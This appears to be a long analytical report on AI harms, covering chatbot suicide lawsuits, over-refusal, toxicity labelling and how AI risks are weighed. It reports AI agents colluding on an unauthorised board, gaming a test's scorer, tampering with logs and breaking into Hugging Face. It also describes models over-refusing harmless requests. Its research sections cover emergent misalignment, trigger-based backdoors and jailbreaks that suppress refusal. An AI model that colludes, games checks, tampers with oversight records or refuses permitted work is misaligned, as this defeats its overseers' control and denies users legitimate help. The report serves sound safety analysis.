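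The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose or only because it wants to avoid a trial, so this settlement is weak evidence about what caused Setzer's death.

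Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him draft a note. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's October 2025 rules ranked song lyrics and self-harm equally, but the family's complaint is about enforcement.

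OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises its court filing, in which the company says the chatbot told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Both sides could be right about the facts, since Raine may have been at risk for years and still have died because of what he read in his last weeks. The repeated advice to seek help would matter much less if the chatbot also gave him practical help with suicide in between.

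In February 2026 a Californian court coordinated the Raine case with others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs in the twelve cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A separate federal suit concerns ChatGPT's alleged part in a man's killing of his mother and himself. In April, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the judge had refused to dismiss or pause the suit.

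More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several families, filed one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The group says he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If this account is accurate, OpenAI could not point to earlier illness in its defence, as it does against the Raines. But it comes from one side, and families do not always know what a teenager has been thinking. Two other plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

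Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. That charge may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state can show that an advertisement was misleading without showing what caused a particular suicide. It also recalls the ISO/IEC advice not to use "safe" as an adjective. Juries can be persuaded that a digital product harms mental health. In March 2026, one in Los Angeles awarded $6 million to a woman who blamed the addictive design of social media for harming hers. As of early December, the families suing OpenAI did not yet know whether it would be held legally responsible.

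### How many users are in danger

The first large estimates came from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), when ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users (roughly 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent (roughly 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (roughly 1.2 million) showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million by February 2026. If the shares had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

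These are counts of people in distress, most of whom would have been in distress without a chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The real figure for ChatGPT's users will differ because their mix of ages and countries differs from that of the world population. A long list of users who died therefore cannot show that the product killed them or that it is harmless, since even a small rise in the rate would add thousands of deaths a year.

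The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector finds 1,200 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, about 1,000 people, so nearly half its flags are false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the new version of GPT-5 followed its guidance 91 per cent of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 per cent. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Better compliance probably prevents some injuries, but OpenAI did not report how many users recovered, got worse or died.

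### What the experiments found

Experiments are the best way to separate cause from coincidence. In the largest, Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks in 2025. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer.

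*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to testing cause, because its control group did not use a chatbot. For three weeks, 183 participants either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played a game. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the result as no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did so reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This last finding is a correlation, because the trial did not assign people to see the chatbot as more human.

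The result is reassuring for the average user, within limits. With about 90 people in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, which is a moderate size. It has almost no chance of detecting a rare disaster. If the chatbot gravely injured one user in 1,000, the trial would most likely have included no such case, yet a service with 100 million similar users would injure 100,000.

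Observational studies can follow more people for longer, but they provide weaker evidence about cause. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the posts of Reddit users who took up AI companions with those of similar users who did not. It found that companion users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and also expressed emotion more freely. People may start using a companion just as their lives take a bad turn, and matching users by their past posts cannot fully rule this out. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews work in which some users reported both less loneliness and more problematic use, and in which Replika users felt intense loss after the company changed or ended their relationships with the chatbot. A company can therefore hurt some people by withdrawing a risky feature too abruptly.

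Chatbots can also help. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults at Dartmouth College, Heinz and colleagues compared Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about six points on a 27-point scale among participants with depression who used Therabot, and by fewer than three among those on the waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make any treatment look more effective by comparison. Even so, the trial is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot's words can change a clinical condition, and they can probably make one worse as well as better.

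No experiment has tested the most serious allegation, and none will, because no ethics committee would assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that encourages suicide. Researchers could instead study changes that companies make anyway. When OpenAI updates its model, for example, they could compare emergency admissions among users before and after. They would need the company's cooperation and access to suitably protected health records.

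A model that helps a suicidal teenager plan a suicide is a hazard, even if nobody knows how many teenagers have died as a result. Engineers do not need to wait for a court to decide whether a chatbot caused a particular death before they address it. The lack of a count does affect how urgently a developer should treat the risk and how much it should spend on it compared with other risks.

### Psychological injury in law

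Section 234 of Britain's Online Safety Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm and does not require a diagnosis. The definition includes harm from how people spread content, such as sending it repeatedly to one person, and harm from content that leads people to hurt themselves or others. Duties elsewhere in the Act set the limits. For example, the content from which services must protect children includes material that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". A single coarse joke would not meet that test. As enacted in 2023, the Act applied mainly to search engines and to services on which users share content, so a companion chatbot that offered neither search nor content sharing could fall outside it.

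The European Union's new Product Liability Directive sets a much stricter test than the definition from Fearnley and colleagues, which covers passing distress. The directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim compensation for death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, the damage should affect the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. This excludes Reddy's day of fear but includes a depressive illness diagnosed by a doctor.

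The Directive also helps claimants with proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the court can presume whichever of these the claimant shows is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This could matter in a case like Raine's, where the developer understands the product far better than the family does. But according to the preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the Directive, so applicants rejected by the hiring model would have to rely on equality law.

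A diagnosis is a sensible threshold for compensation because it limits claims to damage that a doctor can verify. Prevention requires an earlier threshold, because a developer that waited for medically recognised damage before testing a companion chatbot would discover the hazard only after its customers had been harmed.

### When the picture shows a real person

Sexual images are the clearest example of content that people often call offensive but that can injure somebody. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users replied to ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of Grok's images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to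 show children. The estimate did not separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures, so it does not give the number of victims. On 9 January X restricted image requests to paying customers, and a few days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation.

Feinberg's tests distinguish these pictures from pornography, even when the nudity is the same. An adult who asks for an erotic picture of an invented adult has consented, and anyone else can look away. The woman in an altered photograph has not consented, and looking away does not protect her, because her colleagues and family may still see it. She also has interests at stake that are unrelated to disgust, including her reputation, privacy and sometimes physical safety. By Feinberg's definition this is harm, even if she never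 becomes ill.

Tort law allowed people to sue over some kinds of offensive conduct long before AI. In *The Offensiveness Torts*, Abraham and White (2023) point to three wrongs that require conduct to be "offensive" or "highly offensive": offensive touching, publishing true private facts about someone, and intruding on someone's privacy. In each, the offence concerns a particular person's body or private life, so a passer-by who merely dislikes what he sees has no such claim.

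The European Union has now put the distinction into its AI law. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that came into force in July. An image of child sexual abuse can be illegal even if it resembles no real child, so that part of the ban needs reasons beyond protecting identifiable victims, such as the use of these images to groom children or the time police lose trying to find a child who does not exist.

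The ban is a safety requirement as well as a content rule, because it addresses a known hazard. A blanket ban on nudity would prevent the same injuries, but it would also stop a medical student from making an anatomical drawing.

### Who decides what offends

A developer that wants to filter offensive text usually starts by paying people to label examples as toxic or harmless, and trains a program to imitate them. The labellers often disagree. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate more than 100,000 online comments. People who had been harassed, younger people and those who identified as LGBTQ+ were more likely to call a comment toxic. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that labellers with more racist attitudes rated anti-Black remarks as less toxic and were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. For DICES, a dataset of conversations with chatbots,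 Aroyo and colleagues asked 123 people to judge each of 350 conversations, because a few labels per conversation would have hidden the disagreement.

Taking a majority vote produces a label without resolving the disagreement between labellers. Suppose a remark offends nine in ten members of a group that makes up a tenth of the labellers, and two in ten of everyone else. Then 27 per cent of labellers will call it toxic, so the program will learn to treat it as harmless. A developer that recruited only members of the group would get the opposite result from the same text. Neither panel has made a mistake, and the developer has to choose whose reactions count, however many answers it averages.

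Experts disagree about dangerous answers too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's answers to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Judgements about injury are therefore subjective to some degree, as judgements about offence are. But clinicians are predicting whether a patient will recover, go into hospital or die. The outcome can prove them wrong, whereas no later event can show that a labeller was mistaken to feel insulted.

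In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after an effort to avoid offending some users offended many others. The company had tuned the image generator to show a variety of people, so that a request for a picture of a doctor would not always produce a white man. The generator also drew black and Asian people as German soldiers of the 1940s and gave the American Founding Fathers a variety of races. Google explained that it had not allowed for requests in which variety was plainly inappropriate, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended, refusing some harmless requests altogether. Nobody seems to have been injured, but Google did not begin restoring the feature until late August.

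In 2023, AI models often refused harmless requests. That year, Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. With its standard instructions, the version of Meta's Llama 2 they tested refused 38 per cent of the questions outright. Developers have since made large improvements. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.02 per cent of the harmless requests in its own tests, down from 0.15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. These results can't be compared with those from XSTest, because Röttger and colleagues chose questions to provoke mistaken refusals. Even at a rate of 0.02 per cent, a service that received a billion harmless requests a day would refuse 200,000 of them.

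Filtering offensive language harms some people more than others. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that programs trained on popular collections of labelled text were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if its author was African American. A filter meant to protect a group from abuse can therefore silence its members. Someone who has been raped may also find that a chatbot will not discuss it because the words resemble pornography.

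Some refusals can put people in physical danger. A father whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may ask a chatbot what dose would be fatal. If the model misclassifies his question as a sign of planned poisoning or suicide and gives only a general warning, he may lose time he needs. The engineers in the wildfire example limited false alarms as well as missed fires. A developer should likewise limit mistaken refusals as well as missed harmful content, with a stricter limit on refusals that could damage someone's health than on those that would only deprive a user of a joke.

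## Whether offensive and dangerous behaviour have the same causes

Offence and injury are different outcomes, but they may have the same cause. Smoking, for example, stains the teeth and damages the lungs, so a dentist who sees the stains has good reason to ask about the patient's lungs, even though the stains are harmless. If one fault in a model can lead to both slurs and dangerous acts, a developer who ignores the slurs may overlook the fault. Separate frameworks for offence and danger would then make that mistake more likely.

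### Training data as a common cause

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a common cause as a reason to study offensive and dangerous behaviour in a single field. In their view, hate speech and bomb-making instructions from a language model have the same origin, which is the properties of the text on which developers first train it. They offer no experiment to support this claim.

Offensive and dangerous behaviour both depend on training data. A model that had never read a racist post or a chemistry textbook could hardly imitate one or explain the other, so a developer can reduce both problems by removing documents before training. But training data also explains everything else a language model writes. The relevant documents differ too. Racist abuse is common in forums and comment threads, whereas the knowledge needed for a bomb may come from textbooks that contain no abuse. Deleting every slur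 would therefore not remove the chemistry, or vice versa.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that many of the catastrophes people fear are "scaled up" versions of social harms that others already study, such as damage to democracy. That is plausible for elections, but an epidemic is a different kind of harm from the offence caused by an ethnic joke.

If changing a model's offensive behaviour also changed its dangerous behaviour, or the reverse, that would be better evidence that the two share a cause.

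### Insecure code and praise for Nazis

Researchers first reported such a result in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

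The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, praised Nazi ideology and declared that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

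A single change to the model led it both to praise Nazis, which is offensive, and to advise hiring a killer, which is dangerous. The training examples contained neither kind of response. This is much stronger evidence of a common cause than the remark about training data.

For comparison, Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Neither had this effect, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters, since quietly giving a customer dangerous code is malicious in a way that supplying it for a lesson is not.

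The third comparison model learned to comply with harmful requests but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused requests that were plainly harmful. Complying with a harmful request and giving harmful advice unprompted therefore seem to be different faults. The joke and the epidemic both begin with a user who asks for something forbidden. The companion chatbot that encourages a teenager's thoughts of self-harm may be closer to giving harmful advice unprompted.

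Harmless-looking examples can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then trained a fresh copy on the sequences without the instruction to be evil. That copy gave malicious answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

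These experiments measured what models wrote in reply to a few test questions, and another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers. Some answers gave dangerous advice, such as hiring a hitman, but no one was killed as a result. Betley and colleagues warn that the scores may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### The "toxic persona"

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who could examine GPT-4o directly, looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code, while training on good advice about those subjects did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars responded with advice to rob a bank.

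They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training and turned up each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten had the strongest influence on malicious answers, and the strongest of all was one they called the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious. They could suppress the malice in the misaligned models by turning this feature down, or by training the models a little more, on about 200 good examples.

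OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that a model learning to predict text picks up the habits of many types of people and can act like any of them. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to act like a malicious person, who would both insult people and endanger them. OpenAI's later post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features, associated with a helpful assistant, have the opposite effect.

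One study gives the training-data claim some of the support it lacked. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. So the training data matter, but descriptions of wicked characters seem to link offensive and dangerous behaviour more than slurs or bomb manuals do.

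Researchers have since tested how general the mechanism is. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that models trained on different kinds of harmful examples end up with the same internal representation of misalignment. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but general misbehaviour is the more stable and efficient solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), however, found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training helps to predict where it will appear. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, copied the pattern of activity from one model into a related one, which caused misbehaviour on many subjects but in fewer than 3 per cent of answers.

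### Models trained to swear

Insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt people, so these experiments don't show what happens when the training examples are merely rude. The pseudonymous forum user megasilverfist tested this in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025).

The test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Llama first wrote short, polite accounts of subjects taken from Wikipedia article titles. Another model rewrote these accounts, adding plenty of swearing but keeping the facts the same. Two checks then removed any rewrite that was hostile, derogatory or inaccurate, leaving about 2,000. One copy of Llama was trained on the profane versions and another on the polite originals, and both then answered the questions that Betley and colleagues had used.

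An automatic judge rated many of the swearing model's answers as badly misaligned. The swearing itself partly lowered the ratings, even after megasilverfist told the judge to ignore it. In an early trial, the judge had given 10 out of 100 to a coarse but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault. So megasilverfist read the 75 worst-rated answers and judged only about ten of them clearly malicious. The politely trained model produced no clearly malicious answers.

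Most of the other answers sounded like someone who swears a lot. The model's answers about ruling the world included a global minimum wage and a ban on most fossil fuels. One of the nastier answers told the user to find out where a woman who had left was living. That is more sinister than swearing, but far less extreme than a plan to enslave humanity.

The crude training therefore made this model mostly rude and occasionally malicious. The model's small size doesn't explain why the effect was mild, because megasilverfist had already reproduced the insecure-code result on the same model. But the finding depends on one person's judgement of 75 answers, and relatives checked ten of those judgements.

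A second forum experiment supports the same conclusion. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) describes training a model on harmless text about excrement. On the first attempt, the model gave some misaligned answers, although most were fine. The post suggests that the training may have taught the model to ignore a social norm, but calls this explanation "unbelievably vague".

*There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a follow-up by megasilverfist, compared the internal changes that different kinds of bad training cause and found at least two distinct groups. If that holds up, training on harmful advice may bring out a malicious persona and training on bad language a rude one, with some overlap between them. This would also be compatible with the finding of a single representation, since that finding came from training on harmful examples.

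All these experiments changed the model through training. An assistant that tells one crude joke because a user asked for it has not been trained in this way, so these experiments are not evidence that the joke will make it dangerous.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025) reports two separate patterns of activity inside a model. One tracks whether a request is harmful, and the other tracks whether the model will refuse it.

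The researchers gave models harmless requests and then asked whether each request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. They answered yes when the researchers strengthened the harmfulness pattern, but generally still answered no when the researchers strengthened the refusal pattern. Some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's rules, weaken the refusal pattern but leave the harmfulness pattern largely intact. A model can therefore classify a request as harmful and still grant it.

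A refusal is poor evidence that a request is dangerous, since a model may also refuse a request that it represents internally as harmless. The internal patterns for harmfulness also differ somewhat between kinds of harm, while the pattern for refusal is more uniform. A model can therefore give the same apology when asked for an ethnic joke or a recipe for anthrax, even though it represents the two requests differently.

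Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found more in common between offensive and dangerous behaviour. They looked for the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that matter most when it answers harmful requests, and set them to zero. They needed to remove at most about one parameter in 100,000, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under several kinds of jailbreak, and did nearly as well as before on most ordinary tasks.

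Researchers identified a set of parameters using only requests for malware, and the same parameters also mattered for generating hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. This is the most direct evidence that offensive and dangerous answers share some internal mechanisms. Models with these parameters altered could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks. A little retraining on harmful examples largely restored such answers, which shows that the models had also kept the dangerous knowledge.

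Hate speech, pornography and malware may depend on the same parameters partly because developers prohibit all three and train models to refuse everything prohibited in much the same way. Orgad and colleagues found that the parameters behind harmful answers were much easier to separate from the rest in models that had gone through alignment training. In one family of models, the separation grew gradually as that training proceeded. If this explanation is right, a company that also banned horoscopes might find that they depend on the same parameters. The altered models also refused harmless questions about money more often, which fits the explanation, but nobody has tested it with an arbitrary ban.

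There are also signs of separation between types of harm. In an exploratory study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that the pattern for violence was more similar to the general pattern for harm than the pattern for hate speech was. Some differences between categories existed at the start of training, so they may reflect vocabulary more than anything the model had learned about harm.

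### The same fault in a chat window, an agent and a robot

Another argument for linking offensive and dangerous behaviour is that any failure to do what the developer intended deserves attention, because its consequences depend on what the model is connected to. This argument applies even if the two have different causes. A person reading an answer in a chat window can ignore it, but an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks, acts without waiting for a reader. A weakness that is trivial this year could therefore become serious next year if the developer gives the model more tools.

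The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best example so far. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to the summary Greenblatt (2026) published under the same title, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

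According to METR, about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

Cheating is a familiar fault in chatbots. A chatbot that says it has checked a calculation when it hasn't is going against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did, but it usually wastes only a few minutes of the user's time. The agents had tools, several days and one another's help, and they broke into another company's computers. The attack required no offensive language, so a test for slurs would not have warned of it.

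A record of smaller cheats might have been more useful. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not the broad malice that training on bad advice had produced. Learning to cheat seems to lead to worse cheating, while learning to swear seems to lead mostly to rudeness. Company frameworks already count loss of control as a severe risk, but a false claim about a calculation falls far below their thresholds.

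Research on robots supports the other side of the argument. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then made ten scored attempts per task in unfamiliar rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

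Astra played the toy piano and fitted parts on a conveyor without failing. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package out of place. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Progress has still been quick. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly and did much better when they supervised a pre-trained controller.

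Most of these failures look like clumsiness. A robot that drops a plate has failed to do what its developer wanted, but it has no toxic persona, and better training data about villains would not improve its grip. The most likely cause of a crushed hand in the warehouse is therefore different from the cause of a slur or of cheating.

Khlaaf's distinction between doing what the developer wants and being safe also applies to the successes. In the coffee-making task, the robot passes if at least 150 millilitres of water go through the filter and no more than 5 per cent is spilled. With 300 millilitres in the kettle, it could spill a tablespoonful and still pass. That is a good result in a simulation, but if the water were boiling, the spill would burn a hand beside the cup.

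### What a broken rule is evidence of

A rule-breaking output that harms nobody can still reveal something about the model, and how much it reveals depends on the rule. Suppose one model in 100 has a serious hidden fault, such as a tendency to work against the people who supervise it. Suppose 60 per cent of the faulty models will tell an ethnic joke when a user coaxes them, and 30 per cent of the sound ones will too. Hearing the joke raises the chance that a model is faulty from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Now suppose half of the faulty models try to tamper with a log during testing, but only one sound model in 200 does. A single attempt raises the chance from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, even if the log was a dummy.

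These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Measuring them would require records like those METR has called for. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents, preferably with independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

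When a model produces abuse, whether anyone asked for it matters as much as the wording. Unrequested abuse, such as Gemini's instruction to a student to die, is a reason to check for something like the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect that feature before a model's answers showed anything wrong, so a developer with access to the model's internals need not wait for a second abusive answer. Good behaviour in tests does not rule out such a problem. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave malicious answers only when the question contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, and these models would have passed an ordinary test without the trigger.

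When a model tells a crude joke that a user requested, the joke is mainly evidence that the model failed to refuse. Orgad and colleagues give some reason to think that refusals on very different subjects depend on a shared mechanism. The developer should therefore find out how the user got the joke and try the same approach on a request for the forbidden laboratory step. If the model refuses, the joke probably doesn't indicate a more dangerous weakness. If it complies, the developer has found a way to get the model's help in causing an epidemic before any attacker has used it.

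## Whether such different harms can be ranked on one scale

A developer that follows up every broken rule in this way will soon have more faults than it can fix before release. One might make the assistant insult users unprovoked, and another might let it help somebody start an epidemic. Under the catastrophe view, the framework covers only the second fault, so there is nothing to compare. If the framework covers both, as the broad view holds, the developer must decide which to fix first, how much to spend on each and whether either should delay the release.

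Engineers would multiply each harm's severity by its likelihood, as with the table saw, and compare the result with an accepted level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

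Each of these limits covers one kind of harm, so applying it doesn't require comparing a plane crash with an insult. Some standards do combine different kinds. MIL-STD-882E, for example, puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same severity category. That equivalence is a judgement, since no measurement could establish it, and nobody has yet made a similar judgement for insults.

### Fifty-two million insults and one epidemic

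Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest quantifying harm by combining how badly a system affects each person with how many people it reaches. They drew on a January 2023 workshop whose main example was a person who feels worse about their body after scrolling through social media. The participants considered this harm fairly insignificant for one user but catastrophic for a system with millions of users a day.

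The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a billion people each have ten conversations a week with an assistant, or 520 billion a year. If one in 10,000 contains an unprovoked insult, the assistant causes 52 million offences a year. Suppose the assistant also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that attackers start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year.

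To compare the two, the developer has to express an insult as a fraction of a death.

| One offence counts as | 52 million offences equal | Worse than the epidemic's 100 expected deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred-thousandth of a death | 520 deaths a year | Yes |
| A millionth of a death | 52 deaths a year | No, but of similar size |
| A billionth of a death | 0.05 deaths a year | No, by a factor of about 2,000 |

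The two harms are equal when an insult counts as about two millionths of a death. The ranking therefore depends on this weight, which nobody has measured, and on the chance of the epidemic. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be ten deaths, and insults at a millionth of a death each would rank first.

Economists could try to estimate the weight of an insult relative to a death by asking what people would pay to avoid the insult. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so a millionth of a death is worth about $10 and a billionth about one cent. Most users would probably pay between one cent and $10 to avoid a nasty answer, which still leaves a thousandfold range. Surveys might narrow it, although people are bad at pricing tiny harms and the rich will offer more than the poor.

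A developer may not need an exact weight for each insult. If nobody would defend counting one as more than a ten-millionth of a death, or about a dollar, the insults come to at most roughly five deaths a year. The epidemic then ranks first unless its yearly chance is below about 1 in 190,000. Ziosi and colleagues mention a more general version of this approach, called robust decision making, which is used in planning for climate risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. Its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

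Deciding what to do about a harm also depends on how much it costs to reduce. Suppose that halving the number of insults would cost $100,000, while halving the chance of the epidemic would cost $100 million. If an insult counts as a millionth of a death, reducing insults prevents about 500 times as much harm per dollar, even though the epidemic is the larger risk. If an insult counts as a billionth of a death, money spent on the epidemic does about twice as much good. A developer should therefore rank the remedies as well as the harms, but that ranking also depends on the unmeasured weight of an insult relative to a death.

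### Three ways to avoid adding up

A framework could set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. For example, it might allow one unprovoked insult in 100,000 conversations and forbid the release of any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen. Nobody would then have to decide how many insults are as bad as one death, and specialists could set each limit in units that suit that harm.

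Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether a model that fails one risk threshold should be judged unacceptable as a whole. If so, a limit on insults can block a model that is safer than its predecessor in every other way, and the company will be tempted to set that limit so loosely that it never blocks anything. Some industries let an operator accept one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, but comparing the two requires a common scale. A model may also narrowly pass fifty separate limits and still carry more total risk than anyone would have accepted.

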